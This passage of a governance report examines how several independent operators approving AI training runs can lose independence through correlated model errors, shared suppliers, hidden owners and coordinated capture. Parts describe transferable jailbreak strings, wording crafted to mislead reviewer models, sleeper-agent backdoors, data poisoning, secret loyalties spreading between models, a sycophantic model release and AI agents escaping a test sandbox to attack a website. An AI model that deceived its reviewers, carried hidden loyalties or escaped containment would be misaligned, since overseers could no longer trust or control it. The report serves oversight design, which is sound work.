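The correlation between models depends heavily on the task. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 it cites as typical of human forecasters. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini on 62 tasks, although a group of other models averaged 0.90. Anyone choosing operators because their models differ would need to test those models on the kind of report the models will read.

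Comparing models in pairs can also understate the risk that they all fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on the same 5.2% of the problems, but a statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. The 5.2% represents only 17 problems, and a mistake in the answer key would look the same as a joint failure. The result still supports the earlier warning that pairwise correlations do not determine how often five operators fail at once.

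### Why similar errors are not capture

None of these correlations means that one actor controls the models. Kohli's judges made the same errors mostly because they flagged contradictions where people saw none, and those errors served nobody's interests.

However, an attacker can look for errors it can exploit. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou, Wang and colleagues found strings of characters that made small open models obey harmful requests. The strings also worked in up to 88% of attempts on GPT-3.5 and 54% on GPT-4, models the researchers could not inspect. They worked in only 2% of attempts on Claude 2, so differences between models can also limit such attacks.

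If five of the seven operators use similar models to review safety reports, a developer could search for wording that misleads all five models and put it in its report. It would not need to bribe, threaten or replace anyone, so the minimum capture number would not reflect this risk. Human reviewers who check the model's conclusions make this harder if they read the report and not just the model's summary.

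### What suppliers can do to operators

Operators can also share a supplier, and some suppliers can deliberately affect all their customers. Ghanem and Al-Bander call the technical components whose failures an AI system inherits the "substrate". They list the model, the data used to adapt it, the connected tools, the safety filters and the hosting. All of these depend on chips. The table rates what a supplier of each component could do to an operator.

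| Component | Switch the operator off | Alter its behaviour | Observe it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Slowly, by withholding new ones | Possibly, through software updates | Usually not |
| Cloud hosting | At once | Possibly, if keys or programs are on its servers | Yes: usage, and sometimes content |
| Model on the supplier's servers | At once | Yes, by changing the model | Usually |
| Model on the operator's own machines | No | Only before delivery | No |
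| Training data | No | Only before training | No |
| Software tools | Yes, if updates install themselves | Yes, through an update | Yes, if the tool can send data out |

**Chips.** Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in early 2026 that Nvidia's chips provided more than 60% of the world's AI computing power. Most of the rest came from chips that Google and Amazon designed for themselves. But the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures the main AI chips of all three, so an operator that switches from Nvidia's chips to Google's still depends on TSMC. In July 2025 China's internet regulator questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors in its chips, and Nvidia replied that its chips had no "kill switches". If so, a cut in supply would hurt operators gradually, because the chips they already own would keep working.

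**Cloud hosting.** A cloud company can act much faster. The market research firm Synergy Research Group estimated that in late 2025 Amazon held 29% of the worldwide cloud market, Microsoft 20% and Google 13%. Britain's competition authority found that Amazon and Microsoft each received 30% to 40% of British spending on basic cloud infrastructure. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry after reports of mass surveillance. A month later, a fault at Amazon's data centres in Virginia disrupted services around the world, including the messaging app Signal.

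Silence counts as refusal in the seven-operator example, so such a fault would block every approval if it took three operators offline. A cloud company that wanted to force an approval would have to obtain the operators' keys or change what their staff see, because taking operators offline can only block approvals.

**Models.** Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated in late 2025 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models through suppliers' servers. One update to such a model can affect every customer. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed bad ideas, and withdrew it within days. An operator that runs a downloaded model itself avoids such changes but keeps whatever the developer trained into the model.

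**Training data.** The non-profit Common Crawl publishes a huge free archive of web pages. In *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (2024), Baack found that at least 30 of 47 language models released between 2019 and 2023 had used it. *Three Ceilings* (2026) cites an audit that found models from different families were linked by common data, training on other models' answers and similar methods of shaping behaviour.

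An outsider may be able to influence several models by planting text on the web. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that 250 planted documents were enough to make models of four different sizes produce gibberish when a prompt contained a certain phrase. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models have. Gibberish is also much less useful to an attacker than a false approval.

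**Software tools.** In a 2024 survey by the Linux Foundation, which hosts the PyTorch project, 63% of organisations that trained models used PyTorch. In December 2022 an attacker slipped a malicious package into a preliminary version of PyTorch, and the package copied files and access keys from users' machines. Errors can be as disruptive as attacks. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including some at airlines and hospitals. Ghanem and Al-Bander mention a safety filter that shipped with most of its rules silently switched off.

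Nvidia probably could not decide any of the seven operators' votes, so it would not count as a controller. A company whose model reads the reports and drafts the verdicts for five operators might be able to decide all five votes, especially if nobody repeats the model's work.

### Secret loyalties in a common model

An AI system has a secret loyalty if it is disposed to serve one person or group while appearing to serve its users. Such a model might judge safety reports carefully unless they come from a certain company. Forethought thinks leaders of AI projects are the most likely to create secret loyalties, especially once AI systems have replaced the employees who might object.

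Nobody has publicly documented a real case, but researchers have built models that hide their behaviour in a similar way. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert weaknesses when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, and testers who did not know the trigger could easily have missed it.

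A secret loyalty could spread from one AI model to many. In Forethought's scenario, a chief executive orders AI systems to make the next generation secretly loyal, and that generation does the same to its successors. This would require AI that can do most of the work of building its successors. A loyalty could also spread without such AI, because many companies adapt another developer's model instead of training their own.

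*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le et al., 2025) showed that a trait can pass between models unnoticed. The researchers gave one model a fondness for owls, had it write lists of numbers, and trained a second model on those lists. The second model named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. The effect appeared only when both models started from the same or a closely matched base model. A preference for owls is much simpler than a plan to favour one company, but the result suggests that removing suspicious text from training data may not be enough to stop a trait spreading.

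Forethought advises governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. This helps if one provider corrupts its own product, but not if all the providers have adapted the same developer's model, because a secret loyalty in that model could survive in every product. Five operators that bought from five different companies could then all approve the same dangerous run for the same hidden beneficiary.

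A model's brand name is a poor guide to its origin. Kim and colleagues found that models sold by Google and by another company, Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two. Comparing errors can reveal a likely common origin, but probably not a secret loyalty, which may not affect any answers until its trigger appears.

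Operators could instead require suppliers to disclose which base model each product is built on, and limit how many operators use the same one. Under the five-of-seven rule, a secretly loyal model could not force an approval alone if no more than four operators depended on it. Preventing it from blocking an approval alone would require a limit of two operators per base model, so the seven operators would need at least four separately developed base models.

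## Are many operators safer than one?

Giving seven operators at least four separately developed base models would cost money, as does every other measure that keeps operators separate. The case for spending it rests on four premises: several operators can do the job, capturing one does not give the captor control of the others, the operators still free will notice the capture and act in time, and the extra protection is worth more than it costs.

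### Testing the four premises

Whether several operators can do the job depends partly on the companies they check. In September 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that the companies have let evaluators in but have not given them the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. A developer that hesitates to open its files to one evaluator will probably resist opening them to seven, unless the law requires it.

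Whether an attacker who captures one operator also gains control of the others depends on who the attacker is. A bribe to one director buys one vote, but a president who can dismiss the heads of two agencies can control both. The same seven operators can therefore be well protected against a company but poorly protected against a government.

An incident in July 2026 gives some support to the idea that outsiders notice trouble in time. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, about 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from their closed environment during a test of hacking skills, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. But Hugging Face had a strong reason to look, because it was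 the victim. When an operator is captured, the others see only a signed approval like any other. Once five approvals exist, the two remaining operators can do little except object in public.

In the earlier example with a common event, going from one operator to seven cut the risk of a forced approval from 10% to 2.0%. Tripling the group to 21 did not reduce the risk further, although every new member adds expense and another place where secrets can leak. The premise can therefore easily be true for the first few operators but false for the rest.

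### The case against a single AI project

The same dispute exists about the organisations that build AI. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, compares one Western project with several. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.

Their main worry about a single project is that it would concentrate power, partly because hardly anybody outside it could check it properly. Rival developers employ people who understand the technology and would gain from exposing a competitor's misconduct. Without rivals, few outsiders would have the skill to find a secret loyalty in a model. The only AI systems capable of inspecting the project's models would be its own, whereas several developers could use their systems to inspect each other's models.

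With a single project, fewer people would also have access to advanced AI. Companies that compete for customers have to sell their best systems, or at least good ones, to keep up. A single project could keep its best system for itself, leaving everyone else weaker by comparison.

Hadshar and Davidson also expect the government and a single project to become closely linked. The president's attention is limited, so the government can work much more closely with one project than with five. The government would also depend on that project for its AI, so it could not follow the advice in Forethought's later report on AI-enabled coups to buy AI from several providers. This dependence would make the supplier's refusals more effective than Anthropic's were, but whoever captured the supplier would gain influence over every department that used its models.

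A single project could have rules against all this. The law could limit its political spending, make it publish its risk analyses and make it let many companies sell services based on its models. Hadshar and Davidson reply that such rules are policies that a later leader can reverse, whereas a company with competitors has to respond to those competitors to survive.

### The case for a single project

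Hadshar and Davidson concede that centralisation could reduce racing between Western developers, who may neglect safety for fear of falling behind. They think the effect could be modest, because regulation can also slow a race and companies sometimes compete to look more responsible. The effect on the race with China is unclear. Pooling the West's computing power might give the United States a long enough lead to slow down later, but it might also prompt China to pool its own.

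They also concede that centralising could improve security, because one project has fewer systems to defend and could get the government's best protection. However, it would also be a more tempting target, and a very large project would have more staff and buildings to protect than several small ones. They call the overall question very unclear and guess that centralisation is "probably net bad". The coup report similarly advises against centralisation unless it is necessary to reduce other risks, though it warns of a serious danger even with several projects.

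Others put much more weight on these advantages. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that start-ups could not protect their models from Chinese spies without government help, and that a clear lead would give an American national project room to be careful. According to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, most of the gains would come from an international project that has a monopoly on developing AGI and stops the leading country from sliding into dictatorship. The project would also benefit countries outside it, so that they would have less reason to steal its models or race against it.

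The best argument for a monopoly seems to be that every additional project adds another chance of disaster. The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares inventions to balls drawn from an urn, one of which might be deadly. If each of five projects has an independent 5% chance of building an AI that escapes control, the chance that at least one does so is about 23%. If the projects use similar methods and make the same mistakes, the chance is lower, and it drops to 5% if they always fail together. Correlated failures, which weaken a group of operators, would therefore make a group of developers safer in this respect.

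Having more developers makes a disaster more likely, because one careless developer may be enough to cause it. It also makes it harder for any one developer to seize power with AI, because others may be able to match it. Which danger is larger depends on how hard AI is to control and how far the developers' leaders can be trusted, and nobody has good measurements of either.

Neither argument settles how many organisations should check AI, because the number of checkers need not match the number of projects. Each additional developer creates another chance for an accident, whereas under a five-of-seven rule an additional careless checker cannot approve anything alone. However, the number of developers does affect who can do the checking. Checkers need people who understand the most advanced models, and if only one organisation has ever built such models, most of those people will be its current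 or former employees.

### Dispersed power and the price of manipulation

Political scientists have a more general argument for dividing decisions. In a 1961 article on American cities, Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren called a system of government polycentric if it has many centres of decision-making that are formally independent of each other. Defenders of such systems argue that anyone who wants to manipulate one has to win over more people. Similarly, George Tsebelis argued in *Veto Players* (2002) that change becomes harder as more actors must consent to it.

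Ostrom and his colleagues added that whether the centres really function independently is an empirical question. Tsebelis's argument also means that dispersed vetoes protect whatever is already in place, including a harmful system.

The argument that more operators raise the price of capture also depends on how much money they have. Suppose capturing an operator costs an attacker as much as the operator spends on staff and security. A single operator with a budget of seven units then costs seven units to capture. If seven operators share that budget, each costs one unit, and capturing the five needed for a false approval costs only five, so dispersal has made manipulation cheaper. Dispersal would raise the price only if the operators had more money in total, or if extra spending on a single operator had diminishing returns. If the price of capture grew with the square root of the budget,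 for example, the single operator would cost about 2.6 units and the five would still cost five. Diminishing returns seem likely, since a second lock adds less security than the first, but they may not be that steep.

A dispersed system also needs somebody to enforce its rules. Tomašev and colleagues imagine a market in which many AI agents trade services with each other. To keep it safe, they would separate the market from the open internet, let agents reach outside data only through approved gateways, and have people verify what the agents produce before it affects the real world. Some body has to choose the gateways and appoint the verifiers. An attacker who controlled that body could favour or cut off any agent in the market without capturing a single one. An attacker could do the same in the seven-operator example by controlling whoever keeps the membership list.

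### When rivals have to slow down together

A slowdown of AI development would require rivals to act less independently. Every developer may prefer that all slow down, but one that slows alone loses ground to those that carry on, as does an operator that refuses alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this problem. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a letter asking developers to pause large training runs for six months. No developer paused, although tens of thousands of people signed the letter.

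In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out his plan. First, outside evaluators would work permanently inside each company. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

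Critics quickly described this as a cartel. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race its chief executive wanted to slow, and asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* had already noted that a company that helps set a safety threshold influences when its competitors' models can pass it.

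These objections do not show that a slowdown is wrong, because a company can have a selfish reason to propose a good rule. A body able to slow every developer could also stop one and spare another, which matters more for operator diversity than the companies' motives. An attacker who captured that body would not have to approach the companies. The body's power would depend on what the companies share.

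| What developers share | What each still decides alone | What an attacker gains by capturing the shared part |
|---|---|---|
| Standards | Whether its own model passes, and whether to do more than the standard requires | A weak or slanted rule for everyone, which outsiders can usually read |
| An evaluator | Whether to release a model after the verdict | False verdicts on any developer, which outsiders can rarely check |
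| Decisions to pause or resume | Very little | The power to stop or release everyone's models |

Shared standards reduce operators' independence the least, provided that companies may exceed them. Loupia (2026), in *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*, recalls that Daimler, BMW and Volkswagen agreed not to compete on cleaning exhaust gases beyond what the law demanded, although they had the technology to do so. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen a total of €875 million, while Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the agreement. A common safety standard for AI could likewise become a limit that companies agree not to exceed.

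Whether sharing an evaluator is safer depends on the threat. Suppose four developers each hire a different evaluator, and each evaluator has an independent 10% chance of capture. The chance that all four are captured is 0.01%, and the chance that at least one is captured is 34%. If the developers share one evaluator, both chances are 10%. Sharing is therefore worse if the danger is that one actor controls every verdict, and better if one dangerous model is enough to cause a disaster. Requiring two independent evaluators to approve every model would be safer than sharing one in both cases, because the chance that both are captured is only 1%.

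Money matters here too. Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years, according to *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, an opinion article in The American Conservative that is hostile to the plan. That is $200 million a year, a tiny part of Accenture's revenue of about $70 billion, so the firm could afford to lose the contract, but the people who do the evaluating may not be able to.

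Antitrust risk is greatest when developers make decisions jointly. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) examines a scheme in which a developer whose model fails a safety test pauses work on it, and the others then pause work on similar models. If each developer decides for itself, the scheme raises little antitrust difficulty. If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses, the scheme is riskier but defensible. A formal agreement among the developers may be illegal whatever its purpose, because they would be jointly restricting what they produce.

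Felstead notes that a pause works because of features such as a duty to notify other developers, verification and penalties for cheating, and that these same features prove an unlawful agreement. They also take away a developer's ability to act alone. An agreement's antitrust risk is therefore a rough guide to how much independence the developers have lost, though a poor one where a government is the likely attacker.

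### What competition authorities have said

Amodei asked for an antitrust exemption, a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", but American officials have mostly answered that companies can cooperate on safety without one. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulation and an exemption, according to The Indian Express's *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, though he called this his personal opinion. OpenAI's chief lobbyist also saw no need for a waiver to talk about safety with Anthropic and Google.

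Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, offered a meeting to any developer with a concern. It also reports that Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, said antitrust law does not prohibit legitimate work on safety and security. Woodward mentioned a 2014 policy statement that allows companies to share technical information about cyberattacks. The statement would probably cover warnings about a dangerous flaw in a model, but it does not clearly cover the talks about release dates or the speed of development that a slowdown would involve.

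Friendly officials cannot stop private lawsuits. In September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's xAI), alleging an illegal agreement to slow AI. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements. A losing defendant would owe three times the damage. The companies could argue that a slowdown makes everyone safer, but in 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected a similar defence from engineers who had banned competitive bidding because they thought it endangered the public.

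Official reassurance can also become a means of control. In July 2026 the Antitrust Division relaunched a programme under which it tells companies in advance whether it intends to challenge a plan. Four weeks later it withdrew a letter issued under that programme in 1987, according to Lent and Schwartz (2026), in *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One*. If all the leading developers relied on one such letter to coordinate their pace, an official could pressure them all at once by threatening to withdraw it.

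A law that required every developer to slow down would remove most of the antitrust problem, because developers who obey a law are not conspiring. Amodei asked for such a law at the end of November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) lists several proposals, including a pause of 60 to 90 days before a developer can use a new model to build the next one, and government power to block training or releases.

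The power to block particular models carries a much greater risk of capture than a fixed pause that applies to everyone. A fixed pause leaves an official little to decide, so an attacker gains little by controlling her. In the United States, a president could probably direct whoever held the blocking power, so the quorum that approves or blocks a run would matter even more. By early December Congress had passed neither proposal.

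### What each additional operator costs

A secret is more likely to leak when more operators hold it. If each operator has a 2% chance a year of leaking a developer's safety report, the chance of a leak is about 13% with seven operators and 35% with twenty-one. Hadshar and Davidson's distinction between systems and people applies here too. Seven operators with ten readers each may leak no more through their staff than one operator with seventy readers, but a hacker can try seven networks instead of one.

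Delay depends more on the share of operators that must reply than on the number of operators. Suppose each operator takes ten days on average to reply, with a constant chance of replying each day. The fifth of seven replies then comes after about 11 days, and the fifteenth of twenty-one after about 12. Waiting for all seven takes about 26 days, because one slow operator holds up the rest. An 11-day wait may be acceptable before a long training run, but would be too long in an emergency like the attack on Hugging Face, which was over in three days.

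Sharing a decision also makes it harder to say who is to blame for a bad one. Tomašev and colleagues mention this "problem of many hands" among AI agents, and it applies to organisations too. Each of seven operators may read a report less carefully because six others will read it. Suppose a careful operator misses 10% of dangerous runs and one that skims misses half. If all seven skim and their errors are independent, at least five of them miss the same dangerous run 23% of the time, so the group does worse than one careful operator.

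In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan describes this kind of shirking among guards at nuclear sites and adds that people who believe they have a backup may take more risks. If a quorum halved the danger of each training run but made developers confident enough to start three times as many, the total danger would rise by half. The space shuttle's boosters had two rubber seals at each joint, one behind the other. In December 1982 NASA concluded that the second seal might not hold if the first failed, and stopped classifying it as a backup. Some managers and engineers still counted on it in January 1986, when a joint failed and the shuttle Challenger broke apart.

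## How to measure independence and act on its loss

Operators could lose their independence from one another and carry on unchanged, as NASA did after losing its backup seal. They need a way to measure that independence, and rules that take effect when it declines.

### Grading an audit from 0 to 3

Ghanem and Al-Bander propose to replace the yes-or-no question of whether an AI audit is independent with three grades, each from 0 to 3.

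| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What technology it shares with the audited system | Who could have altered the evidence unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The audited party, which reviews itself | The same model, tools and hosting | The AI system, which wrote the report |
| 1 | The same management, through a second team | Tools, filters or hosting, but a different version of the model | The provider, which keeps the logs |
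| 2 | An outside firm that the audited party hires and pays | At most a cloud company | The provider, but only before it signs and commits the record |
| 3 | A third party, such as a regulator or insurer, that appoints and pays it | No AI components | Only someone who breaks the secure hardware |

The audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three grades, because an attacker needs only one weakness. A captured auditor will approve anything, an auditor that uses the audited company's model misses the same faults, and altered records can support any conclusion. So an audit that uses the company's model gets a 0 even if a regulator appointed the auditor.

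Ghanem and Al-Bander model a conventional audit, in which an internal team uses a second AI agent from the same model family to recheck the first agent's work from the provider's logs. Their main result is that this audit finds and reports 5.9% of the faults that the first agent missed and that leave a trace in those logs. The second agent catches 9.9% of these faults, because they assume that 90% of its misses have the same cause as the first agent's. They also assume that the team reports 60% of what it finds, which lowers the 9.9% to 5.9%.

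Nobody has measured either figure in a real audit. With other plausible values the result ranges from 2.0% to 15.7%, and Ghanem and Al-Bander warn against quoting such figures as detection rates for a real system. The comparisons between set-ups are more useful. On these assumptions, hiring outsiders helps much less than changing the technology. An outside firm that uses the audited system's model family catches 8.9% of the kinds of fault it handles worst, while an internal team with different technology and tamper-proof records catches 51.6%.

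Critics of the lowest-grade rule include its own inventors. Audits with an overall grade of 1 range from 0% to 51.6% in the worst case, so the single number hides large differences between them. Multiplying the three grades ranks audits slightly better. Averaging them is clearly worse because it gives 92% of possible audits more credit than they deserve under the model, while the lowest-grade rule does so for 27%. It seems best to publish all three grades.

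The scheme can't be applied to operators unchanged, because it measures an auditor's distance from the company under audit, not from a government or from other auditors. If one regulator appointed and paid seven auditors, all seven could get a 3 for control, even though an attacker would need to capture only the regulator. Ghanem and Al-Bander also assume that controllers do not collude in ways the grades don't cover, which rules out much of coordinated capture.

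A quorum can also tolerate some weak members, so the lowest grade in the group is too strict a measure. Suppose the seven operators have grades of 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 and 3 and share no controller. An attacker who starts with the weakest operators has to overcome a grade of 2 to get the fifth signature and force an approval. To block an approval, the attacker has to overcome a grade of only 1. The quorum doesn't give the same protection if all seven operators read the same logs, because the developer could mislead the whole group by altering those logs, if it has the access to do so, without capturing anyone.

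### Mapping the seven operators

Ghanem and Al-Bander's procedure includes a chart of who deploys, pays for, hosts and can instruct the auditor and the audited system, with contracts and payment records as evidence. For a group of operators, the chart must also cover each operator's owners, its funders, the people who appoint or dismiss its leaders, its essential suppliers, and the governments with legal power over it. An investigator can use the tests of control described earlier to decide where to look.

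The investigator then notes whether each party could, before the group decides, make the operator sign, only silence it, or do neither. A party that can silence an operator can withhold its approval, because silence counts as refusal.

Suppose country A's government chooses the heads of its agency and university and pays most of the international body's budget. The company in country A owns the company in country B. The investigator finds no other links, merges the operators that one party can direct, and recalculates the minimum capture number for forcing and for blocking.

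| What the investigator counts | Captures to force an approval | Captures to block one |
|---|---|---|
| Names on the membership list | 5 | 3 |
| Parties that can make operators sign or refuse | 3 | 2 |
| The same, plus parties that can silence operators | 3 | 1 |
| The same, after A's government takes over the company | 2 | 1 |

The last row shows why the count has to be repeated after elections, mergers and new laws. It should also be repeated after a change of main supplier or a court ruling such as Trump v. Slaughter. Repeating it on a fixed date each year is useful too, because some changes of control happen without any public event.

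Merging becomes harder when two parties can direct the same operator. Both the parent company and the government of country B may be able to direct the company there, so the operator belongs in two groups. The investigator can then test every combination of parties instead of merging. Twelve parties give 4,096 combinations, which a computer can check almost instantly.

Some links will remain unknown. When a supplier will not disclose what an AI system is built on, Ghanem and Al-Bander allow a technology grade of at most 1, on the principle that "unknown is not independent". An investigator can apply the same principle to operators by treating all those with unidentified controllers as one group. This may be too harsh, so the investigator should publish the result with and without this grouping.

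The map of operators also depends on who draws it. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, rated six arrangements for governing AI on a four-step scale and said the most important next step was to have other people rate them. Two teams could map the operators separately and publish where they disagree.

### How Mozilla traced a hidden owner

A 2016 case shows how much an investigator can learn from public records. StartCom, in Israel, and WoSign, in China, were certificate authorities, companies that issue the digital certificates browsers use to recognise genuine websites. *WoSign's Ownership of StartCom* (Markham, 2016) set out what Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, had found in company registers. Around 1 November 2015, fifteen shareholders had transferred StartCom to a new British company. That company belonged to a new Hong Kong company, which belonged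 to WoSign. WoSign's chief executive, Richard Wang, was a director of StartCom and both new companies.

Mozilla required certificate authorities to report such changes, but neither company did. Wang denied the change when Mozilla asked him in February 2016, and in September he was still calling them two independent companies. After Markham published the findings, Wang replied that the transaction was not finished. StartCom had also threatened legal action against a former employee who tried to draw attention to the matter.

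All the ownership records were open to anyone who paid a small fee, but the full chain took ten months to become public. Interpreting it still required judgement. *StartCom & Qihoo Incidents* (Sleevi, 2016) discusses whether to treat StartCom as independent, as a subsidiary of WoSign, or as a subsidiary of Qihoo, a Chinese internet company. Mozilla (2016) decided to distrust new certificates from both StartCom and WoSign, citing the concealed takeover and WoSign's backdating of certificates to evade a deadline. Google (2016) reached a similar decision and noted that Apple had too.

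### What votes and refusals reveal

A map shows who could control an operator, and the operator's past conduct may show whether anyone does. The best evidence of independence is that the operator refused something wanted by a person with power over it, the refusal changed the outcome, and the operator's director kept her job. Written dissents also help, especially if each operator must publish its own before learning how the others voted.

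Unanimous decisions prove little about whether operators are independent. If seven independent operators each judge correctly 95% of the time, they will all agree about 70% of the time, and the probability of ten unanimous decisions in a row is about 3%. If each is right 99% of the time, that probability rises to about 49%. The same record could therefore be suspicious or ordinary, depending on the operators' accuracy, which nobody knows. Unanimity also doesn't show that the seven operators checked the report independently, since their errors may be correlated.

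Dissent can also be misleading evidence of independence. An attacker who controls all seven operators but needs only five approvals can tell the other two to refuse every time. An operator that refuses everything will also appear to resist capture, although it may be working for someone who wants approvals blocked.

A better test is to send every operator two similar reports, one with a planted fault and one without. This measures both missed faults and false alarms, and shows which operators fail together. Ghanem and Al-Bander say that such dependence can be estimated only if someone knows, independently of the audited system, whether a fault is present. Like other behavioural evidence, the test misses a controller who waits for one important case before acting.

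### Certificate Transparency

The web already has a rule that requires different operators. Under Certificate Transparency, certificate authorities submit the certificates they issue to public logs, which return signed receipts. Website owners can then check the logs for certificates they never requested. Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* normally requires a certificate to carry receipts from two logs if it is valid for up to 180 days, and from three if it is valid for longer. In both cases, the receipts must come from logs run by at least two different operators.

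Chrome used to require each certificate to have a receipt from one of Google's own logs. *Chrome Removes “One Google Log” Requirement from Its CT Policy* (Ristić, 2022) explains that there were few other log operators in the early days. *Chrome CT Policy Update* (O'Brien, 2022) announced the present rule, which applies to certificates issued from 15 April 2022. By then Chrome had been auditing receipts for a year.

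The rule measures little beyond the number of organisations. Hardenize's *Certificate Transparency SCT Auditing* describes how a certificate authority and two log operators could conspire to produce a certificate with valid receipts that never becomes public. An attacker would therefore have to capture three organisations, or two if the authority also runs a log, as Let's Encrypt does according to its *Certificate Transparency (CT) Logs*. Hardenize adds that one country might compel them all, and that one flaw could compromise several logs because most ran the same program. The software has since become more varied. IPng's *Certificate Transparency* describes an operator that runs two different programs, one written by Google.

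This modest requirement works partly because cheating leaves proof. If a log operator signs a receipt for a certificate and never publishes the certificate, anyone who has the receipt can show that the operator broke its commitment to publish. A false approval of a training run is harder to expose, because a captured operator can always say it made an honest mistake.

### Caps and automatic recounts

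A cap on votes stops one controller from using several operators to outvote everyone else. The *Bylaws* of the CA/Browser Forum, where certificate authorities and browser makers agree on common rules, allow one vote per organisation and none for its affiliates. Symantec, Verisign and Thawte shared one vote because they had the same owner. But a cap works only if somebody knows which organisations are affiliated. StartCom and WoSign both voted in seven ballots after WoSign took over StartCom, though their votes never decided the result.

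Caps on countries are easier to apply but have side effects. Suppose each government controls the operators on its territory, and the group counts at most two votes from any country but still requires five for approval. An attacker then has to capture three controllers instead of two to force an approval. But only six votes now count, so country B's government can block approval alone, as A's already could. The Forum also requires two-thirds of the votes from certificate authorities and a majority of those from browser makers, so creating more certificate authorities does not help anyone outvote the browser makers.

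An automatic recount merges votes as soon as operators come under common control, which prevents a captured majority from delaying the recount. But a government could exploit this rule by openly taking over a company it cannot persuade, thereby cancelling the company's vote. The group would then have to replace the lost member quickly, or the remaining operators would be easier to block.

The group must also decide what happens to earlier approvals. Google attributes each receipt to whoever ran the log when it issued the receipt, so selling a log does not invalidate old certificates. In 2020 Apple retired a DigiCert log after a possible theft of its signing key, but gave earlier receipts limited value. Both rules depend on knowing when control changed. After a concealed takeover like StartCom's, the group would have to re-examine every decision made since the actual date of the takeover.

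### Expiry, delay and disclosure

If an operator's authority expires unless someone renews it, a captured operator cannot keep its vote forever. Each new Certificate Transparency log accepts only certificates that expire within a fixed range of dates, so operators have to keep submitting new logs. In *Call for 2027 Log Shards* (2025), one operator reported in June that it had already submitted its logs for 2027. Each renewal is a good time to check again who owns and funds the operator. However, whoever renews operators can remove an uncooperative one by doing nothing, which attracts less attention than dismissing it. Staggered expiry dates limit how many operators can lapse at once.

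Delays give outsiders time to object. A new CA/Browser Forum guideline needs at least seven days of discussion, seven of voting and 60 of review, or 74 days in total. A change to an existing guideline needs the same discussion and voting periods but only 30 days of review, or at least 44 days in total. These waits would be too long in an emergency, so operators could delay approvals but let stops take effect immediately. A delay helps only if someone outside the group can read enough of the file to find the problem.

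Rules could also require operators to disclose any government order that affects their vote. Secrecy laws such as China's may forbid this. An operator could partly get around such laws by regularly stating that it has received no secret order and stopping when it receives one, though a government may be able to force it to continue. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes certificates in which bidders for contracts swear that they have not consulted their competitors. Operators could similarly swear that nobody has threatened or paid them to vote a certain way. A captured director would probably sign anyway, but a false statement is easier to prosecute than a bad judgement. The paper also cites evidence that paying informants a share of fines produces more good tips. Such rewards could help expose secret orders, since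 employees are the people most likely to know about them.

### Reserve operators and the choice to stop

A reserve operator abroad can take over when a member is closed or cut off. A copy is enough to preserve records. Boneff (2026), in *An update on Google-hosted Mirrors*, reports that Google was shutting down its copies of old certificate logs because the Internet Archive now has them. A reserve that makes decisions needs trained staff, its own funding and access to confidential reports, so it costs nearly as much as a full member and can leak as much. It also helps only when a member stops responding. If a captured operator keeps answering and refuses every request, the group has no clear reason to replace it. Someone must decide when a reserve takes over, and an attacker would try to capture that person.

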